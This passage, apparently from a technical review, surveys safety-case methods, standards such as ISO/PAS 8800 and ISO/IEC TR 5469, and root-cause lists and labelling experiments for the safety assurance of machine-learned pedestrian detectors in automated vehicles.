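The top-level claim in Burton and Herd's argument, G1, is that the learned function fulfils its safety contract. For example, the contract might require the function to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres and limit how often it may miss that tolerance. The strategy for supporting G1 is to identify the functional insufficiencies and their causes, and then to reduce or contain them. Broken hardware and software bugs need a separate argument. The structure combines earlier proposals, including AMLAS, the University of York's stage-by-stage method for assuring learned components.

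| Claim | What the developers assert | Root causes it answers |
|---|---|---|
| G2, specification | The safety requirements on the model are complete and consistent | A poorly defined operating domain, or a safety-relevant property that nobody required |
| G3, data | The training and test data are sufficient | Missing or unrepresentative images, wrong labels, test data that are not independent of the training data |
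| G4, design | The technique and architecture can meet the requirements | A model unsuited to the task, poor training settings, differences between development and vehicle hardware |
| G5, evaluation | The trained model meets the requirements | None directly, since it measures what the other causes have left behind |
| G6, operation | The system copes with insufficiencies that emerge in use | Distributional shift and triggering conditions that nobody knew of at release |

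Part of G2 requires the developers to describe the model's limits well enough for the designers of the rest of the vehicle to compensate for them. A known weakness that the developers don't report is almost as dangerous as one they never found, because the designers can't allow for it. If the developers report that the detector is weak beyond 40 metres at dusk, for example, the designers can lower the vehicle's speed or add a sensor.

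Evidence for G3 often reduces one source of uncertainty but adds another. Synthetic images have exact labels, which avoids labelling errors, but triggering conditions can stay hidden if the images don't resemble real streets closely enough. Public datasets have had many users who could spot mistakes, but developers still have to show that the labels are sound and that the images match the place where their own vehicle will drive.

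G4 includes the architecture's operation-time checks for known weaknesses. Burton and Herd expect most realistic applications to need such checks. G4 also covers the step from the laboratory to the vehicle. For example, a team may prune its network by deleting weights so that it fits on a smaller chip. Results from the unpruned network are then not enough to establish how the vehicle will perform.

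For G5, developers test the model against its requirements and also evaluate separate properties such as robustness. They can use each kind of evidence to check the other. For example, if a detector meets every target for robustness and calibration but still fails braking tests, the team chose the wrong properties.

Monitoring falls under G6, as do procedures for restricting, withdrawing and safely updating the system. An update must not improve one property while making another unacceptably worse. This condition is meant to catch side effects like the one in the simulated car described earlier, where a better network reduced the share of crashes that the monitor could prevent.

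Some of the five claims depend on others. If nobody can define the operating domain, G2 is in doubt. G3 is then also in doubt, because nobody can judge coverage of the domain, and so is G5, because the test images may not represent it. Even excellent test results cannot make up for a missing definition, because their meaning depends on it.

### Confidence in context, evidence and inference

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), proposed a way to locate such doubts. Safety cases had grown long and rambling because their writers admitted anything with a possible bearing on safety. Hawkins and his co-authors split the case in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, with their evidence. A separate confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. It attaches to particular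 links in the safety argument, and there are three kinds of link:

- Context: the stated conditions and assumptions are the right ones. An example is that the list of pedestrian types used to plan the tests fits the streets where the vehicle will drive.
- Evidence: a result is suitable for the claim it supports and also trustworthy. A test on 100,000 images may be suitable in principle and still be worthless because someone ran it on an older version of the network.
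- Inference: the supporting claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them. Good data, good design and good test results might all be real and still leave out a cause of failure.

For each link in the argument, developers should give a sceptical reader grounds for believing it, list the remaining uncertainties, and explain why these are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call these uncertainties assurance deficits and compare them to blind spots. The missing evidence could support the link or undermine it. If no test included people on crutches, for example, the developers should ask how likely the component would have been to fail such a test. That question gives them a starting point in the search for contrary evidence, which would otherwise have no limits.

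Published research often does not examine the inference from perception to safety. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) catalogued the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of those supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting feasibility or performance guarantees. One would expect a larger share, because unsafe behaviour often starts with a missed obstacle.

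### The Dow scale

More testing can resolve some doubts but not others. Burton and Herd use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to tell the two kinds apart. A test in which a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians at dusk can illustrate the scale's four levels.

1. Chance in the world itself. Even if the true miss rate were exactly 2%, nobody could predict whether the detector will miss the next person.
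2. Doubt about the measured probability. With 1,000 pedestrians, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 3.1%.
3. Doubt about whether the evidence is complete. All 1,000 people may have crossed dry roads in one city.
4. Doubt about the structure behind the evidence. The team sorted its data by light and weather, but misses may depend on something it never recorded, such as the pattern of a coat against the wall behind.

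Ten thousand more crossings in the same city would narrow the interval at level 2 but leave levels 3 and 4 unchanged. The test report would still look stronger, and a reader could easily mistake the narrow interval for knowledge of the real miss rate.

A second scale grades how severe the uncertainty is at each level. Certainty means full knowledge, mild uncertainty allows a precise judgement, severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one, and ignorance allows none. Burton and Herd reserve the term high confidence for an argument whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This standard is demanding because numbers become less useful at higher levels. Some methods are meant to make numbers more useful there, such as subjective logic, which attaches an explicit amount of doubt to a probability, but someone still has to judge how much doubt to enter. At level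 4, ignorance about what matters in the environment can be resolved only with knowledge from outside the system, such as field reports or data from another sensor.

### One claim under examination: out-of-distribution detection

In the earlier calculation, out-of-distribution detection had to catch 70% of the errors in unfamiliar scenes for the vehicle to meet its limit. G4 includes the claim that this check contains the remaining errors, and that claim has problems at all three kinds of link.

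*Context.* The claim presupposes that unfamiliar inputs will occur and that they contribute noticeably to the failure rate. To verify either assumption, someone must first define which inputs count as familiar. For example, a man on a hired scooter could be a new kind of road user or a pedestrian moving at an unusual speed, depending on how G2 defines the operating domain. For pedestrians, that definition can only be qualitative. Burton and Herd therefore put the uncertainty at level 4, where it may be severe or amount to ignorance. They recommend changing the task instead of refining the definition. If the function has to detect every obstacle, human or not, the argument no longer depends on what counts as a pedestrian. Tighter assumptions about the environment help for the same reason.

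Truly unfamiliar scenes are rare, so developers gather evidence from substitutes, such as synthetic images or photographs from another collection. The rate they measure applies to those substitutes and may not hold for real unfamiliar scenes. For example, a detector that recognises computer-generated snow may be responding to the rendering rather than the snow. Developers also have to separate failures caused by unfamiliarity from failures with other causes, which is difficult in a large network because the causes are entangled. Repeating the test makes the measured rate more precise but does not resolve these difficulties, which lie at levels 3 and 4. Dedicated tests with a wider range of altered images reduce the difficulties but do not remove them.

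We infer that a detector of unfamiliar inputs helps the vehicle only if it flags the inputs on which the model fails. Suppose that a million encounters include 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, and that the model errs in 50 of them. The detector flags 700 of the 1,000, a detection rate of 70%. If it flags errors and harmless scenes equally often, it misses 15 errors. But it may mostly flag harmless scenes, such as streets under fresh snow, which look strange as a whole although the people in them stand out clearly. It could then catch only ten of the 50 errors, a diagnostic coverage of 20%, and miss 40. With the 30 errors from other sources, the vehicle's total would be 70 per million encounters instead of 45.

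To address the last problem, Burton and Herd propose a safety analysis backed by experiments that establish how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they cause wrong outputs. A benchmark score for recognising unfamiliar images does not establish either rate.

### Where learned components fall short of conventional assurance

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) discusses the gaps that developers would have to close before an autonomous system reached integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. Conventional software can be judged against the "4+1" principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly distilled from standards and practice, but each of these principles is hard to meet with learned perception.

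The first principle is that safety requirements must address the ways the software contributes to hazards. Analysts therefore need to name specific dangerous failures, but the semantic gap makes any such list for a pedestrian detector provisional. The second principle is that engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they refine them into detail. In the Warsaw aircraft, that intent was lost during refinement. Much of the detail in a learned component is in the training data, so a reviewer has to judge a collection of images to check whether the intent survived.

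The third principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Testers cannot try every input to ordinary software or to a neural network. They can also analyse the code of ordinary software, but the same analysis of a large network reveals little about its behaviour. The fourth principle is that developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that their own design introduces. In 2005 a Boeing 777 gave false indications and its autopilot behaved dangerously because, after a restart, the software no longer treated a failed accelerometer as faulty. An analyst could have found this in advance by asking what information the software loses when it restarts. Analysts can ask few such questions about a trained network, since nobody decided on its individual steps.

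The "+1" principle requires confidence in the software in proportion to its contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two can fail independently, the engineers needed less confidence in the software than if it had worked alone. The principle is hard to meet for learned perception by effort alone, because extra testing does little to reduce doubts at levels 3 and 4. This makes it even more attractive to share the risk with another system, provided that the two are really independent.

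### Counter-arguments inside the case

Burton and colleagues accept that some assurance uncertainty will always remain and recommend a reflective, iterative approach that shows how strong or weak each safety claim is. A safety case built this way has to include reasons to doubt its own claims, which people who write safety cases tend to leave out. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with writing the case after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork. Hawkins proposes a process in which the team looks for ways the system may not be safe.

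A defeater is a reason why a claim in the case might not hold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim without showing it to be false. In the earlier calculation, the developers claimed 90% coverage for the radar. A trial in which the radar caught only 60% of the people the camera missed would rebut that claim. Discovering that the 90% came from a trial with all pedestrians, not just those the camera missed, would undercut it, because the evidence would no longer support the claim.

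Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a standard part of building a case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that existing safety cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Under the framework, reasoning should be deductive as far as possible, so that the steps that are not deductive are few and easy to find. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the framework's test for justified belief is indefeasibility, which means that after a serious search, no doubt should remain that could overturn the conclusion. Reviewers may also write counterclaims and whole counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

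The team must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete and the top claim has no support until the team has done this for every defeater. In the radar example, the team could refute the undercutting defeater by repeating the trial with only pedestrians the camera missed. Defeaters can also appear after release, when new weaknesses emerge, so the paper proposes a way to decide which to investigate first.

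This procedure improves on a case that lists only favourable evidence, because a regulator can see which objections the developers considered and how they answered them. It has two limits in machine learning. The team can record only the doubts that occur to someone, so ignorance at level 4 may leave no trace in the file. The case can also look complete when the developers have accepted a serious doubt instead of resolving it. Its strength then depends on their reasons for accepting the doubt, which readers have to judge because the notation cannot show whether they are good.

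### Causal models of the operating environment

Burton and colleagues recommend using causal models of the environment and the system to find doubts that a brainstorming session would miss. They expect such models to support more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

The idea differs from the "world models" now common in robotics research, which are learned internal representations that a machine uses to predict what happens next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. An assurance engineer needs to know how worsening visibility or a less reliable sensor affects safety, and a correlation does not establish that effect.

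Suppose a detector misses three times as many people in wet weather. The cause could be water on the lens, umbrellas that hide people's heads, or both. Engineers may not be able to tell from the test records alone whether a lens wiper would help. In a causal model, rain leads to missed people along two separate paths, one through the wet lens and one through umbrellas. Engineers can then test each path, for example by wetting the lens on a dry day. Each path also needs its own requirement, such as a wiper for the first and more training images for the second. A moisture sensor can check during operation whether the assumption of a clean lens still holds.

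In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) present a formal method for modelling the conditions in the environment, the context and the system that together determine when the system can operate safely. Their models combine logical constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that a machine can check. Zou and co-authors see this as a way to close the semantic gap, and they illustrate it by analysing hazards and deriving requirements for automated driving.

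However, a causal model cannot contain a cause that its makers overlooked. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) states the general limit for world models that if a hazard lies outside the possibilities a model represents, calibrating the model's probabilities better will not make it account for that hazard. For example, a diagram that omits umbrellas can be used to answer questions about the lens but not about umbrellas. Causal models are still worth building, because a reviewer can more easily notice a missing arrow in an explicit diagram than a missing kind of image among millions. But they are more likely to narrow the semantic gap than to close it.

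### Whether a convincing argument is possible

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, set out the sceptical position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from what assurance has meant for critical systems, typically fewer than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, so engineers have also relied on a nearly complete understanding of how a system works and how it can go wrong. Machine learning does not offer that understanding, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples and cannot follow the internal operation in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assuring the learned component itself is currently infeasible, and they regard proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI as speculative.

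Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour during operation. Engineers adopted much the same strategy years ago for purchased software of unknown quality. Some guards can be conventional and therefore highly assured. The plan's weak point, they note, is that a guard for a car has to know where the other road users are, which is difficult to find out without machine learning. For such guards they recommend diverse designs, several layers of defence and "micro-ODDs", which are very small operating domains. They treat their own approach and direct assurance of learned components as two ends of a spectrum, and expect practice to need both.

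The billion-to-one argument has less force when the target is less strict. The pedestrian example allows at most 50 uncaught errors per million encounters, a rate that a large test programme could check, so doubts about the billionth case matter less. However, the test programme may not represent the streets. This doubt arises at levels 3 and 4, and a more modest target does not remove it.

Burton and Herd accept much of the sceptics' argument. They write that a convincing argument is "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies" where the environment, the task and the system's behaviour are all highly uncertain. An opaque network that detects pedestrians in unrestricted city traffic fits that description. They reply that developers can remove one source of doubt. If the environment is uncertain but people understand how the system behaves, a safety case that developers build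 up and re-evaluate over time may eventually be convincing. If the network is opaque but its task is simple and well defined, a convincing case might also be possible.

Burton and others built a safety case for a small learned function in a car's chassis control. The function used a technique much easier to analyse than a deep network, and they could rely on facts about the environment and the model that they knew with high certainty. In the lecture *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton ranked three applications by how much uncertainty they leave in the argument. Linear regression that estimates a quantity no sensor measures left the least, followed by a mid-sized technique for predicting trajectories and then deep networks for detecting pedestrians. The chassis example shows that a safety case for machine learning is possible, but it does not show that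 the same approach works for a camera in traffic.

The safety argument for perception has to rely more on restricting how the system is used. For example, a shuttle might carry staff around a fenced factory site at 10 km/h and have to stop for any object in its path. Its designers no longer need to define a pedestrian, because the shuttle stops for pallets and people alike. At low speed, it can also tolerate longer gaps in detection. However, it will stop for drifting plastic bags and cannot leave the site. Burton and Herd propose starting with such restrictions and lifting them step by step as observations from operation reduce the uncertainty. If operation reveals a triggering condition that nobody expected, the manufacturer may have to tighten the restrictions again or withdraw the vehicle until it has a new safety argument.

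Restricting the operating domain and guarding the learned component both move the burden of proof away from that component, and both work best when something simpler can enforce the boundary. A fence can keep a shuttle on its site, a speed limiter can keep it slow, and a clock can keep it off the road after dark. No comparable device can keep out people in unusual clothing, so a safety case that excludes them from the operating domain rests on the unenforced assumption that the shuttle won't meet them.

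## Which root causes experts and standards list

Burton and Herd organise their safety argument by root causes, so developers who use it need to know which causes to look for. The causal model does not supply them. For example, someone has to think of umbrellas before the team can trace the effects of a lack of umbrella images. Developers can start from lists compiled by experts. Expert judgement is a kind of evidence, and its worth depends on who the experts were, how they arrived at their list and whether they worked independently.

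### Nine concerns from Bosch

Several later lists build on one by four engineers at Bosch. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, described nine "safety concerns" about neural networks that perceive a vehicle's surroundings:

1. The development data do not approximate the real world well.
2. The inputs change over time.
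3. People cannot comprehend how the network reaches its output.
4. Nobody knows how the network behaves in rare critical situations.
5. Its confidence values are unreliable.
6. It is brittle, so slight changes to an input can change the output.
7. The test data are too similar to the training data.
8. The results depend on the quality of the labels.
9. The usual metrics take too little account of safety.

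The engineers worked from published research and their own reasoning about deep learning, not from a survey or an experiment. For example, they explain the ninth concern by imagining a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is almost certainly harmless, but a standard metric counts it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car.

Willers and colleagues list as concerns both direct causes of a functional insufficiency and properties that make safety hard to assess. For example, too few training images taken at dusk can make a detector miss people. Overlap between training and test images makes the test score too high, so the developers may release a detector they would otherwise have rejected. To fix this second problem, they need to separate the training and test data more strictly, because a larger training set would not remove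 the overlap.

Some entries also belong later in the causal chain. In Burton's model, unreliable confidence is an insufficiency caused by uncalibrated scores. Brittleness likewise describes how the network misbehaves, so a developer who lists it as a cause still has to find out what in the data or training produced it.

The engineers matched their concerns with ten kinds of countermeasure. Brittleness has five, while four concerns, including incomprehensible behaviour, have only one each. The one for incomprehensible behaviour is a group of methods that, for example, highlight which parts of an image influenced a decision. Willers and colleagues concede that these methods cannot enable an analytical safety evaluation. They also do not specify when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, because in many cases nobody can derive the right threshold analytically.

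### From nine concerns to 24 hazards

Two of the four engineers later revised the list with other Bosch colleagues in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023). They used feedback from domain and safety experts to turn the nine concerns into fourteen, sorted into four groups: the open world, the data, the network, and the network's analysis and evaluation.

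The revision covers specification at greater length. Developers can describe an operational design domain by weather, road type and kinds of road user, but they cannot specify every pattern of pixels. Abrecht and colleagues also separate distributional shift over time, such as the arrival of electric scooters, from a mismatch that exists from the first day, such as a different camera. They also refine the treatment of the loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors during training. A standard loss function does not account for which confusions are dangerous, although mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

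In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich searched more widely. They reviewed literature on several sectors and tasks and listed 24 "AI hazards", their term for the root causes of risks from AI. For each hazard, they cite sources and record when in the life cycle it can arise, whether it concerns the software or the whole application, and what kind of problem it is. Eleven are technical, such as overfitting, three are socio-technical, such as data that discriminate against a group of people, and ten are procedural, meaning they come from what people do during development, such as choosing an unsuitable model or documenting too little. No metric can measure a procedural cause, so the researchers suggest that developers justify their decisions in writing and that a second person check the reasons.

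They call the list preliminary. They compiled it around one industrial application, a network that detects dangerous ground faults in power grids from voltage and current measurements. For this application, they removed discriminatory data from the list of root causes because the measurements do not describe people. The method requires a documented reason for each such removal, which an auditor can then challenge.

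Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, then turned entries of this kind into checks for a driverless regional train. One of its networks marks the pixels of a camera image that show the track. Its labels can be inconsistent because one annotator marks only the metal rails and another the whole track structure. The researchers derived several requirements from this concern:

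- The labelling follows quality guidelines, and the annotators pass a test on them.
- A human inspector reviews more than x% of the labels.
- The team trains the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately altered ones, then tests both on accurately labelled images. The difference in performance must not exceed a threshold ε.
- An automatic method flags suspicious labels, which the team corrects or removes.

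The third requirement is to estimate how much a given kind of labelling error matters for this network. The catalogue leaves x and ε for each project to choose, so a team that works through it learns what to examine but still has to decide what results are acceptable.

### What practitioners report

Interviews can uncover earlier causes in how companies work together. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, asked 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe about errors in labelling sensor data. The companies included a carmaker and several tiers of its suppliers. The researchers extracted 64 candidate themes from 19 interviews, with more than 50 hours of transcripts. They removed themes mentioned three times or fewer and kept 18 types of error in three groups: incomplete, inaccurate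 and inconsistent annotation.

In the first group, interviewees most often mentioned selection bias and the lack of a feedback loop. Without feedback, annotators repeat their mistakes. Interviewees most often mentioned insufficient guidance in the second group and ambiguous instructions in the third. One interviewee complained of guidelines that ran to 140 pages. Another had used a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams. Guidelines also left unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. Annotators told one machine-learning expert that they could do better work if they knew what the data were for.

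Unlike the Bosch list, these answers explain why labels go wrong. For example, a carmaker may write a clear requirement, but the supplier passes on only part of it and the annotator guesses the rest. If the developers correct the labels but not the way requirements are passed on, the next batch will contain the same errors.

Four senior practitioners reviewed the result, and a carmaker's safety expert compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that engineers use in FMEA. The review also revealed a weakness of selecting themes by frequency, because human fatigue and poor automatic pre-labelling came up rarely in the interviews but mattered in practice. Saeeda and colleagues did not measure how any of the 18 errors affects a model's performance, and they call for studies that do.

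Two smaller studies add causes outside labelling. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly about requirements that fall behind a changing system. For example, when a company fits a better camera, the resolution and field of view change, but the documents and tests may still be based on the old one. Interviewees also described software updates that arrive faster than anyone can validate them.

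For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) spoke to ten engineers at one carmaker about leakage, the transfer of information between training and test data. Machine-learning engineers saw it as a problem of how to split the data, while design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data represented the right scenarios. Colleagues can therefore agree that a root cause belongs on the list and still check for different things. The engineers usually noticed leakage because a result looked suspicious rather than through a dedicated tool.

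### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form it can use before a full international standard exists. The document applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers wrong outputs from functional insufficiencies as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors.

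*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out the specification's main requirements and applies them to a traffic-sign detector. Four of these requirements directly concern root causes, and the pedestrian detector with too few umbrella images can illustrate each.

When developers refine the safety requirements on the AI system, they must show where each refined requirement comes from. The source can be a requirement from the surrounding vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario, or the influencing factors or root causes behind insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. For example, a requirement for 98% recall may trace to the braking function without reference to any cause, while a requirement to detect people whose heads are hidden traces to a known weakness. A team can therefore satisfy the tracing rule without searching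 for causes. The team must also justify that its refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the vehicle's safety requirements or for preventing or mitigating the insufficiencies.

*Analysing the data.* Developers must identify possible insufficiencies in their datasets, what caused them, and whether they could violate a safety requirement. The missing umbrellas are one such insufficiency, caused by a recording schedule that covered only a dry summer. The developers then specify countermeasures, such as recording again in autumn, and link them to the safety requirements.

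Developers may change the architecture, the development process or both, but they have to argue that the chosen combination is effective. In the umbrella example, they might show that retraining reduced the missed detections and that the radar catches enough of the remaining cases.

*Reporting what remains.* If the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For example, they must report it if the detector still misses too many people under umbrellas at night, as they would under Burton and Herd's claim G2.

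Developers must also examine differences between the development computers and those in the vehicle, and define safety measures for operation. They follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults.

These duties are more specific about process than about results. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but leaves open how they verify and quantify it. The same difficulty arises with x and ε in the train example. Two manufacturers could both conform yet accept quite different amounts of evidence that the umbrella problem is under control.

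### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the status of both documents

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, January 2024) is a technical report that offers information and possible methods, and its scope is not limited to vehicles. It takes its concepts from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

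The technical report discusses risk factors such as the degree of automation, vague specifications, a changing environment, malicious inputs, hardware problems and the immaturity of the technology. It also warns about models that continue to improve after release. Each improvement moves the model's behaviour further from that of the tested version, so the old tests provide less and less evidence of how the model behaves now.

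In June 2026, ISO listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision but did not name a successor. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists the first edition as published and also gives no successor.

### Where the lists agree

The table sorts the main entries by where the cause lies. The interview column combines the three practitioner studies. Metrics count as specification because they define what developers treat as good performance.

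| Where the cause lies | Willers and colleagues | Schnitzer and colleagues, 24 hazards | Practitioner interviews | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Metrics that neglect safety | Poorly specified operating domain, badly planned performance requirements | Ambiguous labelling instructions, outdated requirements | Incomplete or inconsistent safety requirements | Complex environment, vague specifications |
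| Data | Unrepresentative data, poor labels, overlap of test and training data | The same, plus poisoned data and untrustworthy sources | Selection bias, missing edge cases, wrong labels, leakage | Dataset insufficiencies and their root causes | Training data that miss important cases |
| Model and training | Brittleness, unreliable confidence, incomprehensible behaviour | The same, plus poor design choices, overfitting and underfitting | No separate entry | Technology that cannot meet the requirements | Lack of transparency, vulnerability to malicious inputs |
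| Execution platform | No separate entry | Missing hardware requirements | Sensor upgrades that the requirements do not reflect | Differences between development and vehicle computers | Hardware problems |
| Change during use | Shift in the inputs | Shift in the inputs or in their relation to the right output | Updates that outpace validation | Insufficiencies that appear after deployment | Changing environment, continued learning |

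Specification, data and change during use appear in every column. The execution platform gets the least attention, and its entries differ in meaning. Schnitzer and colleagues consider whether the hardware has enough computing power, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers any difference between the execution platform and the development computers that could affect safety. A cell may be empty only because of what the researchers asked. The interviews concerned labels, requirements and leakage, so the lack of a separate entry for the model does not mean that practitioners consider it unimportant.

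Each of the nine Bosch concerns has a counterpart among the 24 hazards. Only the 24-hazard catalogue includes the choice of an untrustworthy data source. Only the interviewees mention annotators who do not know the purpose of their work and instructions that get lost between companies. Only ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats immature technology as a separate risk factor.

Brittleness appears in list after list partly because the experts read each other's work, so the agreement across the five columns is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent lists would be. Schnitzer and colleagues describe their 24 hazards as an expansion of the Bosch list. Abrecht and colleagues write that the idea of safety concerns had already inspired ISO/PAS 8800. The interviews on labelling also included people who develop safety standards.

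### What a list cannot show

A cause's place on a list is not a measure of how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Saeeda and colleagues counted how often people mentioned each problem, which depends on what they remember and what the interviewer asks about. In the earlier calculation with diagnostic coverage, unfamiliar scenes produced the fewest model errors but the most uncaught ones, which we could not have predicted from counts of mentions. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing every concern on their list does not give an estimate of the probability that a system causes harm. A safety case that reports "all 24 hazards addressed" therefore does not show whether the system stays within a limit of 50 uncaught errors per million encounters.

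Completeness is even harder to establish. The growth from nine entries to 24 is a poor guide because some of it comes from splitting broad entries into narrower ones. Saeeda and colleagues heard no new themes after the fifteenth of their 19 interviews. This suggests that similar experts would have added little, but people with similar experience can overlook the same causes. One interviewee said of unknown scenarios that "we cannot write explicit guidelines for them because they are unknown".

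New technology can also make a list incomplete. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined large language models in vehicles and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. The paper identifies two main problems. The first is value alignment, or making a model act in accordance with human values, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. The second is latency, the delay before the model responds, because even a correct answer is dangerous if it arrives after the car should have braked.

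A team can use the lists like a catalogue of failure modes and ask how each listed cause could arise in its vehicle and what effect it would have there. The team should keep a separate record of causes found in its own tests and in operation, because a checklist based on the published lists will miss any cause they omit. Finding out whether a listed cause makes a detector miss more people requires experiments that vary that cause and hold the others constant.

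## Experiments that isolate root causes

Researchers have run experiments to isolate the effects of wrong labels, rare cases, spurious correlations, training that leaves behaviour undetermined, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The results give a sense of how much each cause can reduce performance, although several of them could often explain the same missed pedestrian.

### Wrong labels

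When an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the training program treats that part of the image as background and penalises the model for drawing a box there. This is worse than losing a training example, because the model learns to ignore someone it should detect. Errors in the test labels instead distort the model's score.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change which models ranked highest.

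In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured how much errors in the training labels harm an object detector. They took a detector pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 598 street scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They then repeated the training with deliberately damaged labels, changing nothing else. The table gives the mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Each figure averages three training runs.

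| Error added to the training labels | Lighter damage | Heavier damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Missing boxes (20% or 50% of all boxes) | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| False boxes (one or five per image) | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Boxes shifted and resized in 20% of images | 39.4 | 35.0 |

The undamaged score varied by only about 0.4 points between runs, so chance does not explain these losses. Another comparison supports the idea that missing boxes mislead the model. Training on 50% more images with a fifth of the boxes missing gave the detector roughly 20% more correct boxes than in the undamaged case, yet it scored 46.2.

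The experiment removed boxes at random, whereas real annotators mostly overlook objects that are small, partly hidden or crowded together. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. The number of objects in KITTI rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of this increase comes from regions that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care", where they left objects unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to the annotators, the missing boxes amounted to only 2.4% of the original total.

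The convention still affected the models. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and was trained on much broader data, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first among six detectors. Both were tested against the same new labels, so a harder test cannot fully explain RT-DETR-L's drop. RT-DETR-L had plausibly learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left unlabelled.

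Broad pretraining can thus protect a model from the omissions of one dataset, and the benefit in this comparison was 12 points. It doesn't make the model good at finding small objects. Grounding DINO's score also fell from 56.9 to 52.1 on the more complete labels of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

Large models now also write labels, and *WorkDrive* (2026) compares labels from two language models for training a system that drives through roadworks. After supervised training, the better labels made the predicted paths 4.9% more accurate. Further training by reinforcement learning, in which the system improves through rewards for its own outputs, narrowed the gap to 1.2%. The effect of a labelling error therefore depends partly on the kind of training that follows. Saeeda and colleagues also found causes that none of these experiments reproduces, such as poorly synchronised sensors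 and labels that disagree between camera and lidar.

### Rare and missing cases

Training reduces the average error over all examples. If the images contain 5,000 cars and 50 seated people, the cars largely determine how the weights change, and the model can reach a low average error and still be poor at finding seated people. If a case is missing from the images, the model's response to it depends on what it learned from other cases.

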